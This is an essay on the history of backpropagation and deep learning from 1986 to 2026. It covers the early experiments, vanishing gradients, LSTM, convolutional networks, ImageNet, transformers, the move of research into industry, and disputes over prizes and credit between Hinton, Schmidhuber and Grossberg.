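The most obvious drawback, according to the *Nature* paper, was that gradient descent might stop at a local minimum. Rumelhart and colleagues found that this was rare in practice. They had trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times, and only two runs failed. Both failed networks had two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output. One gave the right answer for two of the four patterns and 0.5 for the other two, even after 6,587 presentations of each pattern. It could escape the minimum if the learning rate was 0.5 or more.

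Binary addition was the exception. To add two two-digit numbers, the network needed at least two hidden units to handle the carries, and one of them had to send its result to the other. About half the time, the network used the wrong unit for the first carry and then got every sum right except 3 + 3, for which it answered 4. One extra hidden unit prevented this. The *Nature* paper suggests that extra connections generally help because they open paths around the barriers that would otherwise trap the weights.

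Rumelhart and colleagues believed that this answered Minsky and Papert, who had guessed in 1969 that extending the perceptron to more layers would be sterile. Rumelhart's group acknowledged that it had no guarantee of success like the perceptron convergence theorem. In a new edition of *Perceptrons* in 1988, Minsky and Papert replied that backpropagation is only one way to calculate a slope and does not remove the basic limits of improving a solution by small steps. Both sides were partly right, since the experiments refuted the claim that hidden units could not learn but used networks too small to show much about how large ones would perform. Hinton told the University of Edinburgh in 2024 that for years people assumed networks got trapped in local minima without checking whether they did.

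Rumelhart and his colleagues wrote in *Nature* that the procedure "is not a plausible model of learning in brains". Backpropagation sends activity forwards and error signals backwards, and the two passes work differently. In networks with loops, each unit also has to remember everything it did at earlier steps, and the 1985 report says it is unclear how a brain could do that. They still thought the results justified looking for a form of gradient descent that real neurons could carry out.

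### Parker and LeCun

At least two other people found similar methods in the same period. David Parker called his "learning-logic" in a 1985 report for an MIT centre that studied computing in economics and management. Hinton thinks Parker probably invented it after the San Diego group did but before they published. Parker stressed that a network trained this way is a parallel computer that programs itself. This appealed to researchers because parallel computers were then very hard to program.

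Yann LeCun presented his method at the Cognitiva conference in Paris in June 1985, three months before the San Diego report. His paper, written in French, dealt with networks of threshold units, which have no useful slope, so his procedure sent back target outputs for the hidden units instead of error terms. Rumelhart and colleagues called it "roughly similar" to their own. They credited both men in the report and again in *Nature*, where they described the two methods as variants discovered independently.

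The *Nature* paper has only four references: Rosenblatt's book, *Perceptrons*, LeCun's paper and the group's own chapter. It does not mention Linnainmaa, Amari or Werbos. In a 2020 reply to Schmidhuber, Hinton said that Rumelhart had invented backpropagation independently, long after people in other fields, and that the group "did not know the history" when it first published. His account is plausible, because few neural-network researchers had read the earlier work. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams cannot claim to have invented backpropagation first, but they have a strong claim to credit for demonstrating it.

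### Why this version spread

Rumelhart and his colleagues differed from earlier users of the method mainly in what they used it for. Linnainmaa had used it to study rounding errors and Werbos to forecast political change. Rumelhart's group used it to show that hidden units could discover useful features, the problem that had stopped neural-network researchers in the 1960s. They also kept the mathematics simple. The *Nature* paper needs only nine short equations, and Hinton needed only a weekend of programming to try them.

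*Nature* gave the method an audience well beyond engineering, and Hinton worked to get the paper accepted. He guessed that one of the referees would be Stuart Sutherland, a well-known British psychologist, and spent a long time explaining the work to him. By Hinton's account, the family trees impressed Sutherland most, because he could see what each feature meant. Hinton told Mitchell that a referee later confirmed that this example had decided the paper's acceptance. Only Hinton has told this story, but it fits the published record. The family trees do not appear in the 1985 report but take up three of the five figures in the *Nature* paper. The journal received the paper on 1 May 1986 and published it on 9 October.

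The book *Parallel Distributed Processing* came out the same year and reached a different audience. It has over 30,000 citations, according to the Golden Goose Award. Psychologists who bought it for its models of memory and language also found a chapter that explained, with many worked examples, how to train their own network. In 1988 McClelland and Rumelhart published a handbook of exercises with the software on disk, so readers no longer had to write their own programs.

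Timing also helped, because Hopfield had already drawn physicists into the field and researchers had better access to computers. These were still slow, and Hinton's machine in 1986 performed fewer than 100,000 arithmetic operations per second. The advantages all arrived within a few years, so it is hard to say how much each mattered. But Parker and LeCun reported their work at about the same time with less effect, which suggests that the experiments and the places of publication were important.

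Other researchers soon took up the method. Hinton also wrote a 1986 paper on learning distributed representations of concepts, and a Carnegie Mellon report with David Plaut and Steven Nowlan on further backpropagation experiments. Rumelhart was advised to patent the algorithm, but by then its workings were public. In August 1989 a magazine for programmers ran Swaine's *Background on Backprop*, one of a series of columns for which he had also interviewed Parker.

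## From backpropagation to deep learning, 1987 to 2026

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. By 1986 researchers knew how to calculate the weight changes for such networks, but deep networks did not clearly outperform other methods of recognising objects in photographs until 2012. Much of the research in between came from Bell Labs and universities in Munich, Toronto and Montreal. Companies then took over most of the largest projects, and in 2025 they produced more than 90% of notable AI models.

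### Why backpropagation was not enough

In the 1980s, networks with many layers should have given the most impressive results, but they were very difficult to train. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a 2012 paper reprinted with a new preface, attributes this to a shortage of labelled data and computing power. Even in the 2000s, most collections of labelled images held only tens of thousands. *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026) estimates that computing cost about 100 million times as much in 1987 as it does now.

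There was also a mathematical obstacle. To find a hidden unit's error term, backpropagation multiplies the error term from the layer above by a weight and by the slope of the unit's curve. The slope of the logistic curve is never more than 0.25. In a network with one unit per layer and the same weight throughout, the error signal shrinks at least as fast as this:

| Weight | Largest factor per layer | Signal left after 5 layers | Signal left after 10 layers |
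|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.00098 | 0.00000095 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.00098 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If each weight is 1, less than a millionth of the error signal gets through ten layers, so the weights in the early layers barely change. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem, known as the *vanishing gradient*, in his 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich.

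Larger weights do not reliably solve the problem. Hochreiter, in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, explains that larger weights push units towards 0 or 1, where the curve is almost flat. With a weight of 6, an input of 1 and no bias, a unit's slope is only 0.0025, so the error signal is multiplied by 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015. A higher learning rate does not help, because it enlarges the steps in every layer by the same factor. Real layers add up the contributions of many units, but these can cancel out because some are positive and others negative.

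### Convolutional networks at Bell Labs

Yann LeCun joined AT&T Bell Labs in New Jersey after working with Hinton in Toronto. His group made deep networks easier to train by giving them far fewer weights to learn. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network trained on 7,291 handwritten digits, taken from zip codes on mail that had passed through the Buffalo post office, and 2,549 printed digits.

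The first hidden layer consists of four *feature maps*, each of which looks for one feature everywhere in the image. A unit at row r and column c looks at a patch of 5 by 5 points:

h(r, c) = f( b + Σ w(i, j) · x(r + i, c + j) )

where x is the brightness of a point, i and j run from 0 to 4, b is the bias and f is a smooth curve. Mathematicians call this sort of sliding sum a convolution, so the design is a *convolutional network*. Every unit in a map uses the same 25 weights and the same bias. A map of 576 units therefore has 14,976 connections but only 26 numbers to learn.

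The next layer averages the outputs in 2-by-2 blocks, so a small shift in the digit affects the result less. Another pair of layers repeats the process with twelve maps, and ten output units give the answer. The network has 98,442 connections and 2,578 adjustable weights. LeCun's group credited the idea of shared weights to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams and compared the layout to Fukushima's neocognitron.

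The network took three days to train on a Sun workstation and misread 3.4 per cent of the test digits. All the errors were on handwritten digits, for which the error rate was about 4.6 per cent. About half the errors occurred because neighbouring digits had been badly separated before the network received the image.

*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described a larger version called LeNet-5. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal was a co-author. Banks were already using the system to read cheques, several million a day according to the paper's abstract but millions a month according to its introduction. The paper also compared many methods on handwritten digits from Census Bureau employees and high-school students, with 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing.

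| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Single layer of weights | 12% |
| Comparison with the most similar training images | 5.0% |
| Ordinary network, one hidden layer of 300 units | 4.7% |
| Ordinary network, hidden layers of 300 and 100 units | 3.05% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5 with distorted copies of the training images | 0.8% |
| Best support vector machine | 0.8% |
| Three smaller LeNets combined | 0.7% |

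The *support vector machine* was the most important rival to neural networks. It combines the inputs into a very large set of features, then finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Its training problem has no local minima to get stuck in. On a test of 10,000 digits, the two methods' error rates of 0.7 and 0.8 per cent differed by only ten digits, which is about the uncertainty in the measurements. The networks needed less computation to read each digit, but a researcher who cared mainly about accuracy had little reason to prefer them.

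By the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had abandoned neural networks, according to a review in *Nature* by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015). Many thought gradient descent would get trapped in poor local minima. Bengio, quoted in Deep Dojo's *Firsthand history of deep learning*, recalled having to push his students to work on neural networks, because they feared reviewers would reject their papers. In about 2012 the leading computer-vision conference did reject a paper by LeCun and his collaborators, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. These accounts come from people who were later proved right, but the bank system shows that neural networks were already useful when they were out of fashion.

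### The Munich work and long short-term memory

Vanishing gradients are especially damaging in networks with loops, where each time step acts like another layer. If the network must connect a word with one 100 steps earlier, the error signal has to pass through 100 multiplications. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, working at Montreal, Bell Labs and Florence, published another analysis of the problem in *Learning long-term dependencies with gradient descent is difficult* (1994).

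Jürgen Schmidhuber, who supervised Hochreiter's thesis in Munich, worked on two other designs in 1991. In the first, one network predicts each input and passes on only those it failed to predict to a second network, which then receives a much shorter sequence. This works well if most of the original sequence is predictable.

The second design has one network that sets another's weights while both are running. In today's terms, the first network turns each input into a *key*, k, and a *value*, v, and changes the weight from unit j to unit i of the second network by

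Δwᵢⱼ = vᵢ kⱼ

When the second network later receives a *query*, q, it outputs the sum of the stored values, each multiplied by how well its key matches the query, Σ v (k · q). Schmidhuber now presents this design as a forerunner of the transformer.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's best-known answer to the vanishing gradient was *long short-term memory* (LSTM), published in full in 1997. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, an earlier conference paper, give their addresses as Munich and IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, Switzerland. An LSTM network stores information in memory cells, each of which follows the rule

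c(t) = c(t − 1) + i(t) · g(t)

Here c is the content of the cell, g is new information, and i is a *gate*, a unit whose output between 0 and 1 controls how much of the new information enters. If the gate is closed, the cell keeps its content. The slope of c(t) with respect to c(t − 1) is exactly 1, so multiplying the slopes over 1,000 steps still gives 1. A second gate controls when the content affects the rest of the network.

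In one test, every sequence began with x or y, continued with the same series of symbols, and ended by repeating its first symbol. The network had to remember the first symbol to predict the last.

| Method | Steps to remember | Successful runs | Training sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time recurrent learning (a gradient method) | 4 | 78% at best | 1,043,000 |
| Real-time recurrent learning | 10 | 0% | Still failing after 5,000,000 |
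| Backpropagation through time | 100 | 0% | Still failing after 5,000,000 |
| Schmidhuber's two-network predictor | 100 | 33% | 32,400 |
| LSTM | 100 | 100% | 5,040 |

In a harder test, LSTM learned to remember a symbol through 1,000 steps of unpredictable symbols. Its inventors designed these artificial tasks to show the problem it solves, so the results do not measure how much it would help with real data. How much it helped in practice became clear in the 2010s, when companies used it in speech recognition and translation.

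### Canadian funding and the results of 2006

Hinton left Toronto in 1998 to set up a neuroscience unit at University College London and returned in 2001, according to VideoLectures' *Geoffrey E. Hinton*. In 2004 he, Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) to start the Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception programme. Hinton led it for ten years, as CIFAR (2024) recounts, and LeCun was also a member. The federal and provincial governments provide most of the money for CIFAR's programmes, according to Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*. The programme let researchers at several universities keep working together on an unpopular subject.

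In about 2006 members of this group found a way to train deep networks without relying on labelled data for every layer. The method is called *pre-training*:

1. Train one layer of hidden units to reconstruct or model the input. This needs no labels.
2. Treat the activity of those units as the input to a second layer, and train that layer in the same way.
3. Add as many layers as required, then put output units on top.
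4. Use ordinary backpropagation with labelled examples to adjust the whole network.

Hinton's group in Toronto trained each layer as a simplified Boltzmann machine, whose hidden units can all respond to an input at once. This avoided most of the slow settling that the original Boltzmann machine required. Backpropagation then started from weights that already detected useful features, instead of small random numbers.

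Pre-training worked well for recognising handwritten digits and pedestrians, particularly when there were few labelled examples. Its first major application was speech recognition. In 2009 a pre-trained network set a record on a standard small-vocabulary speech test. It was trained on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games, which made training 10 or 20 times as fast. By 2012 Android phones were using later versions of that network.

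Researchers later found that they needed this kind of pre-training only for small data sets. In the long run, it probably mattered most because it persuaded people to try deep networks again, at a time when GPUs were making large experiments affordable. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton also concluded in 2015 that poor local minima are rarely a problem in large networks, though fear of them had been one of the main reasons for abandoning neural networks.

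### ImageNet and the 2012 Toronto network

Fei-Fei Li began ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, at Princeton and continued it at Stanford. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled the pictures. The collection grew to more than 15 million images in about 22,000 categories. An annual competition that started in 2010 used 1.2 million training images from 1,000 categories.

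Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network in 2012. It was much like LeCun's, but far larger.

| | Bell Labs, 1989 | Toronto, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 9,840 | 1.2 million |
| Size of image | 16 × 16, grey | 224 × 224, colour |
| Categories | 10 | 1,000 |
| Adjustable weights | 2,578 | 60 million |
| Hardware | One workstation | Two GPUs |
| Training time | 3 days | 5 to 6 days |

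Each program in the competition could give five guesses per image, and made an error if none was right. A variant of the Toronto network had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Competitors usually improved on one another by much less, and most had designed their features by hand.

Krizhevsky and colleagues also changed how the units worked. They replaced the usual S-shaped curve with the *rectified linear unit*:

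f(s) = max(0, s)

A rectified linear unit has a slope of 1 for any positive sum of its inputs, so an active unit does not shrink the error signal. In a test on a smaller network, training error fell to the same level six times as fast with these units as with units that use an S-shaped curve.

The network had so many weights that it could easily have memorised its training images. To prevent this, the team trained it on shifted and mirrored copies, and used *dropout*, which switches off some hidden units at random during training. When they tested whether depth mattered, removing any one of the five convolutional layers made the results worse, although none contained more than 1 per cent of the weights.

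"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" (2012) said that faster GPUs and bigger data sets would be enough to improve its results further. This was correct, and the need for both favoured organisations that could afford them.

### The move into companies

The affiliations listed in the 2015 *Nature* review show how quickly the researchers moved into industry. LeCun worked for Facebook and New York University, and Hinton for Google and the University of Toronto. Bengio still worked only in Montreal. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had announced the company's AI laboratory in person at NeurIPS, an academic conference, according to Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025).

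Students also moved to industry. According to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, companies hired 21 per cent of new AI PhDs in 2004 and nearly 70 per cent in 2020. Companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. Money explains much of this shift. Google spent about $1.5 billion on its DeepMind laboratory in 2019, as much as US federal agencies spent or planned to spend on AI in 2021. Canada's national computing service could meet only about a fifth of academics' demand for GPUs.

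The latest figures are in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It counts 95 notable models released in 2025:

| Origin | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 87 | 91.6% |
| Companies and universities together | 5 | 5.3% |
| Universities | 1 | 1.1% |
| Other | 2 | 2.1% |

OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. From 2014 to 2025 Google made 191, while the universities with the most were Tsinghua and Stanford, with 26 each, and Carnegie Mellon, with 25. The count is incomplete because the research group Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, for reasons such as record performance or many citations. It also includes only finished models, so a university's total doesn't rise when a company uses its method in a model.

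### The transformer

The main industrial advance in the design of language models was the *transformer*, which researchers at Google published in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Aidan Gomez, one of the eight researchers, was a University of Toronto student on an internship. Attention came from earlier university research in Montreal, where Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio added it to a translation network with loops in 2014 so that the network could use information from any word of the original sentence. The transformer uses attention without the loops.

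For each token (a word or part of a word), a transformer calculates a query, a key and a value, using weights it has learned. It then compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens:

score = (q · k) / √d

attention = e^score / (sum of e^score over all the tokens)

where d is the number of entries in each key. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its attention. Suppose a model with d = 64 has reached "it" in "The dog ate because it was hungry". Counting only two of the earlier words, and with made-up values for q · k, the calculation is

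| Word | q · k | Score | e^score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 16 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.88 |
| ate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.12 |

The new representation of "it" therefore contains much more information from "dog" than from "ate". Without the exponential and the division, the sum would have the same form as the output of Schmidhuber's 1991 network.

The design has two large advantages over Elman's network and LSTM. During training it can process every token in a passage at once, which suits GPUs, whereas a network with loops has to finish one token before it starts the next. The error signal can also pass directly between distant tokens. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length, so a passage of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons and one of 2,000 tokens needs about 2 million.

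### Where the parts of a 2026 language model come from

Companies now disclose little about their strongest models. According to Stanford HAI, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. The table therefore describes a typical design based on published methods.

| Component | Purpose | Main origins |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Calculates how each weight affects the error | Demonstrated at UC San Diego and Carnegie Mellon, 1985–1986; published earlier in other fields |
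| Learned word vectors | Represent each token as a list of numbers | Hinton's family-tree network, 1986; Montreal, 2003 |
| Next-word prediction | Provides a training task that needs no labels | Elman at UC San Diego, late 1980s, for neural networks |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the network for each token | MIT and Toronto, 1991; Google, 2017, on a large scale |
| Adam | Adjusts the step size for each weight | Amsterdam and Toronto, 2014 |
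| Attention | Finds relevant earlier tokens | Montreal, 2014 |
| Word pieces | Let the model handle rare words | Edinburgh, 2015 |
| Residual connections | Carry signals past each layer | Microsoft, 2015, after related work in Lugano |
| Transformer | Combines attention with ordinary layers | Google, 2017 |
| Training on human preferences | Makes answers more useful | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 |

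At Bell Labs in the late 1940s, Claude Shannon was already using statistics to predict the next letter or word of English text, decades before Elman trained a neural network to do it. Hinton's family-tree network covered only 24 people, and Bengio's group in Montreal later showed that the idea worked for ordinary text with thousands of different words.

Residual connections deal with the vanishing gradient. Each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it:

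output = x + F(x)

Adding the input x to F(x) makes each layer's slope 1 plus the slope of F. If F has a slope of 0.05 in each of ten layers, the signal is multiplied by 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.6. Without the added x, it would be multiplied by 0.05¹⁰, or about one ten-trillionth.

The largest contribution from companies was learning how to train very large models. Researchers at Baidu in 2017 and OpenAI in 2020 found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as the model, its training data and the computation grow. This gave companies a reason to pay for much larger models. Leading developers now train on tens of trillions of tokens, and a single training run can last more than 100 days. Their engineers had to learn how to divide one network among thousands of chips, keep it running when some of them fail, and remove poor-quality text from the data. Most universities lacked the computers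 to do this.

Even the latest stage of training has an academic ancestor. Developers give a model problems to solve and reward it for correct answers, often with variants of a rule that Ronald Williams, by then at Northeastern University in Boston, published in 1992:

Δw = η (r − b) · ∂ ln p / ∂w

Here p is the probability the model gave to its answer, r is the reward, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. Backpropagation calculates the slope.

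## Prizes and disputes over who invented what, 2018 to 2026

Between 2019 and 2025, five prizes went to researchers for work that led to deep learning, and Geoffrey Hinton won or shared all of them. Jürgen Schmidhuber and Stephen Grossberg, who both claim early discoveries of their own, have objected that the prizes gave the winners credit for other people's ideas. Most of the publication dates are easy to check, but it is harder to decide how to divide credit between the first person to publish a method and those who showed what it could do.

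### What each prize rewarded

| Prize | Winners | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Turing Award for 2018, announced in March 2019 | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun | Breakthroughs that gave deep neural networks a central place in computing |
| Honda Prize, 2019 | Geoffrey Hinton | Pioneering research in deep learning and help in putting it to practical use |
| Golden Goose Award, September 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland, David Rumelhart | Publicly funded research on human cognition that led to major advances in technology |
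| Nobel Prize in Physics, October 2024 | John Hopfield, Geoffrey Hinton | "Foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks" |
| Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, 2025 | Yoshua Bengio, Bill Dally, Geoffrey Hinton, John Hopfield, Jensen Huang, Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li | Contributions to the development of modern machine learning |

The Association for Computing Machinery, or ACM (2019), gives the Turing Award. The award citation, quoted in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019), refers to "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" but does not name an invention or claim that the winners were first. An article in the association's magazine, *Communications of the ACM*, credits Hinton with having "helped to develop" backpropagation and LeCun with developing convolutional networks.

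The Honda Foundation made a much stronger claim in its announcement, *The Honda Prize 2019 Awarded to Dr. Geoffrey Hinton* (2019), which includes backpropagation among the technologies that Hinton "has created". The announcement mentions unnamed collaborators, but identifies Rumelhart and Ronald Williams as co-authors only in a list of publications.

The Golden Goose Award honours US government-funded research that may have sounded odd or obscure at first but later benefited society. According to FABBS (2024), a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, the winners received it at the Library of Congress on 24 September 2024. They won it for their theory of the mind as well as an algorithm. According to the Golden Goose Award, several researchers had explored ideas related to backpropagation, and Rumelhart, with Hinton and Williams, developed it systematically.

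Two weeks later, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced the Nobel Prize and explained its decision in *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024). It emphasised Hopfield's associative memory, the Boltzmann machine and Hinton's work on pre-training in the 2000s. It also said that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had "reinvented" backpropagation, and cited Linnainmaa and Werbos for earlier work. The Academy considered it more important that the three had trained networks with hidden units to do things that networks without hidden units could not.

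The Queen Elizabeth Prize covered the widest range of work. Li had built the ImageNet collection, and Dally and Huang came from the chip company Nvidia, so the prize also recognised data and hardware. QEPrize's *Professor Geoffrey Hinton* describes Hinton as "one of the researchers who introduced" backpropagation and the first to use it to learn word embeddings.

### How the rules affect who wins

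The Nobel Foundation's statutes limit each prize to three people and exclude the work of anyone who has died. Rumelhart died in 2011, so the Academy could not have chosen him even if it had based the award on backpropagation. The Golden Goose Award can go to people who have died, and it named him 13 years after his death.

The limit of three also prevented the Academy from honouring everyone who published the Hopfield network and the full Boltzmann machine. Hopfield, Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and David Ackley would have made four, and Shun-ichi Amari five. But the Academy chose only two people, and could have added Sejnowski or Amari, who were both alive, without exceeding the limit.

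The statutes prohibit appeals and keep the records of each decision closed for at least 50 years, so nobody outside the Academy is likely to learn the reason before 2074.

It probably also mattered that the prize was for physics. There is no Nobel Prize in computer science, and Hinton told Meyer (2024), in *AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield win Nobel Prize for physics*, that he was very surprised to win because "I am not a physicist". Some physicists complained that the work had little to do with their field. The Academy answered that Hopfield's equations are the same ones physicists use for magnets, and that neural networks helped physicists find the Higgs boson. Backpropagation is much more important to current AI than either the Hopfield network or the Boltzmann machine, but it has weaker links to physics.

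### Schmidhuber's case

Schmidhuber has criticised the Honda Prize, the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize. He set out the principle behind his criticism in the 2015 *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, a response to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's review of deep learning. He argued that researchers may unknowingly reinvent something, but must acknowledge the earlier work once they learn of it. He also thinks people who popularise a method deserve credit for popularising it, but not for inventing it.

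In Schmidhuber (2022), *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*, he announced a point-by-point critique of ACM's reasons for the Turing Award. He summarised his case against the Nobel Prize in March 2025, in a reply to Bradford's *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), an announcement of a public discussion of the prize. The main omissions he alleges there and in his other writings are these:

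| Later work | Earlier work it did not cite | Why Schmidhuber thinks it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Hopfield, 1982 | Amari, 1972 | Amari's network already stored patterns and recalled them from similar ones |
| Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985 | Ivakhnenko and Lapa, 1965; Amari, 1967–1968 | They had already trained networks with hidden layers |
| Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986 | Linnainmaa, 1970; Werbos, 1982 | Linnainmaa published the method, and Werbos applied it to neural networks |
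| Hinton and colleagues, 2006 | Ivakhnenko, 1971; Schmidhuber, 1991 | Ivakhnenko trained eight layers one at a time, and Schmidhuber pre-trained networks without labels |

Schmidhuber's strongest evidence is what the winners wrote later. Hopfield's 2007 survey of Hopfield networks in the online encyclopedia *Scholarpedia* still did not cite Amari's 1972 paper. Schmidhuber says that Hinton's later surveys also left out Linnainmaa and Amari's work on gradient descent. Not knowing about a paper is a reasonable excuse for omitting it in 1982, but a much weaker one 25 years later.

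The Academy did not fully correct the record either. It cited Amari's 1972 paper only as one of six references for a sentence that does not include his name. Its history left out Ivakhnenko.

Schmidhuber goes further and calls the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism". His definition includes unintentional plagiarism, but most people take the word to mean copying, and he has not shown that the winners copied anything. Hopfield cited two of Amari's later papers, so he knew some of Amari's work, but this does not prove he had read the 1972 paper.

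The argument about Ivakhnenko is also weaker than the one about Amari, because Ivakhnenko's method, unlike the Boltzmann machine, could not use hidden units that help only in combination. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski should ideally have cited the earlier method, but they did not republish it.

### Hinton's reply and the value of demonstration

Hinton accepted Schmidhuber's main point about backpropagation in his 2020 reply to Schmidhuber's criticism of the Honda Prize. "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation," he wrote. He said that people in other fields had invented it long before Rumelhart, and that press reports crediting Hinton with the invention were "completely wrong". He added that this was a rare case of an academic feeling he had received too much credit.

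Hinton did claim to be the person who clearly demonstrated that backpropagation "could learn interesting internal representations", and he said that this made it popular. That slightly overstates his role, because Rumelhart was the first author of both the 1985 report and the *Nature* paper, and the three authors shared the work. Hinton's best individual claim is to the family-tree network, which showed most clearly what hidden units could learn.

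Rumelhart was relaxed about priority. He told Anderson and Rosenfeld that there had been at least three independent discoveries, and that he believed Amari had made another. He conceded that his group could have searched the literature more carefully. He thought the difference was that his group had "realized what we could do with them".

Such a demonstration is arguably a discovery in itself. The formulas gave the slope of the error, but researchers could not tell from them whether gradient descent would get stuck or whether hidden units would learn anything useful. They had to run experiments to find out, and the results were new knowledge about neural networks. Schmidhuber partly agrees, since he wrote in his reply to Bradford that Rumelhart's group had demonstrated that backpropagation can produce useful internal representations.

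Spreading a method also deserves credit, because a method that nobody reads about cannot change a field. But it depends more on circumstances, such as the language and journal a researcher publishes in and the price of computing. Schmidhuber estimates that computing was about 1,000 times cheaper in 1985 than in 1970, so Rumelhart's group could run experiments that would have been very expensive for Linnainmaa. These advantages don't make the later work less useful, but they are a reason not to treat the earlier work's obscurity as a sign that it was poor.

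### Grossberg's objection

Grossberg argued on a neuroscience mailing list in October 2024 that the Nobel Prize had gone to Hopfield and Hinton for models they did not discover. His *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes* focused on Hopfield's 1984 paper, which replaced on-off units with units whose activity varies continuously. Grossberg had published equations of this type between 1967 and 1972. In 1983 he and Michael Cohen used a quantity like Hopfield's energy to prove that a large class of such networks must settle into a steady state.

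The physicist Sara Solla replied that Grossberg had ignored Hopfield's 1982 paper. That paper appeared on 15 April, before Cohen and Grossberg's journal received their paper on 1 August. Grossberg answered that he and Cohen had first tried to submit theirs in 1980, to a journal that stopped publishing that year, and that the manuscript was lost in the confusion. He also said he had been told that Hopfield knew of his work. Solla pointed out that nobody can verify either statement.

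On the published evidence, Hopfield had the energy function for on-off units before Cohen and Grossberg, who had the version for continuous units before he did. Grossberg argued that the 1982 function is a special case of theirs, but it could still have come first. Grossberg has a stronger complaint about the Academy, which praised Hopfield's 1984 model without mentioning him.

Solla also compared citations, counting about 27,900 for Hopfield's 1982 paper and 3,300 for Cohen and Grossberg's. Grossberg replied that discovery and marketing are different things. He was right that citation counts can't settle who discovered something first, but they are reasonable evidence of how ideas spread.

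Grossberg objected to Hinton's award, arguing that Amari, Werbos and David Parker had developed backpropagation earlier. Solla answered that the prize was for the Boltzmann machine. The Academy did emphasize the Boltzmann machine most, but it also described the backpropagation work as "a key advance", so the objection had some relevance.

### The claim that the AI boom began in Munich

On 18 June 2026 Schmidhuber published a timeline of his group's work at the Technical University of Munich, with a preface by David Ha of the company Sakana AI. In the preface to Ha and Schmidhuber's *Munich 1991* (2026), Ha wrote that "virtually every core building block" of modern language models came from this one group within a few months. The timeline lists five contributions, two of which appeared in the same report:

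| Date in 1991 | Munich work | Later work | How similar they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | One network that sets another's weights | Transformer, 2017 | Shares the arithmetic of a simplified, linear transformer |
| 30 April | Networks that first learn to predict their input | Pre-training of language models | Similar training task, but a different network and a much smaller scale |
| 30 April | One network trained to imitate another | Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs | Same general idea |
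| 15 June | Connections with a weight of 1 that preserve the error signal | Residual connections, 2015 | Same principle, applied across time steps instead of layers |
| 31 August | Two networks with opposing goals | Generative adversarial networks, 2014 | Same general idea, but language models do not usually need it |

The transformer comparison has a mathematical basis. *Five Months in Munich*, a newsletter article by akmaier written with AI assistance, cites a 2021 paper in which Schmidhuber and two colleagues showed that linear transformers and his 1991 design perform equivalent calculations. But the 2017 transformer also normalised its attention scores, made several comparisons in parallel and kept track of word order, and this combination ran well on modern chips. Calling the 1991 network "the first kind of Transformer" therefore gives one component the name of the whole design.

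Residual connections are the strongest item on the list because there is a continuous line of work from Munich. Sepp Hochreiter's 1991 thesis led to long short-term memory. In May 2015 Schmidhuber and two colleagues published Highway Networks, which used adjustable gates to carry signals past many layers. Microsoft's residual network followed in December. It was simpler because its connections were always fully open, and it became far better known.

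Ha's claim about "virtually every" building block is still too strong. Backpropagation, learned word vectors and Elman's next-word prediction are older than the Munich work, while normalised attention and training on human preferences came later. Both authors also have an interest in the claim, since Schmidhuber led the Munich group and Ha has built on its ideas.

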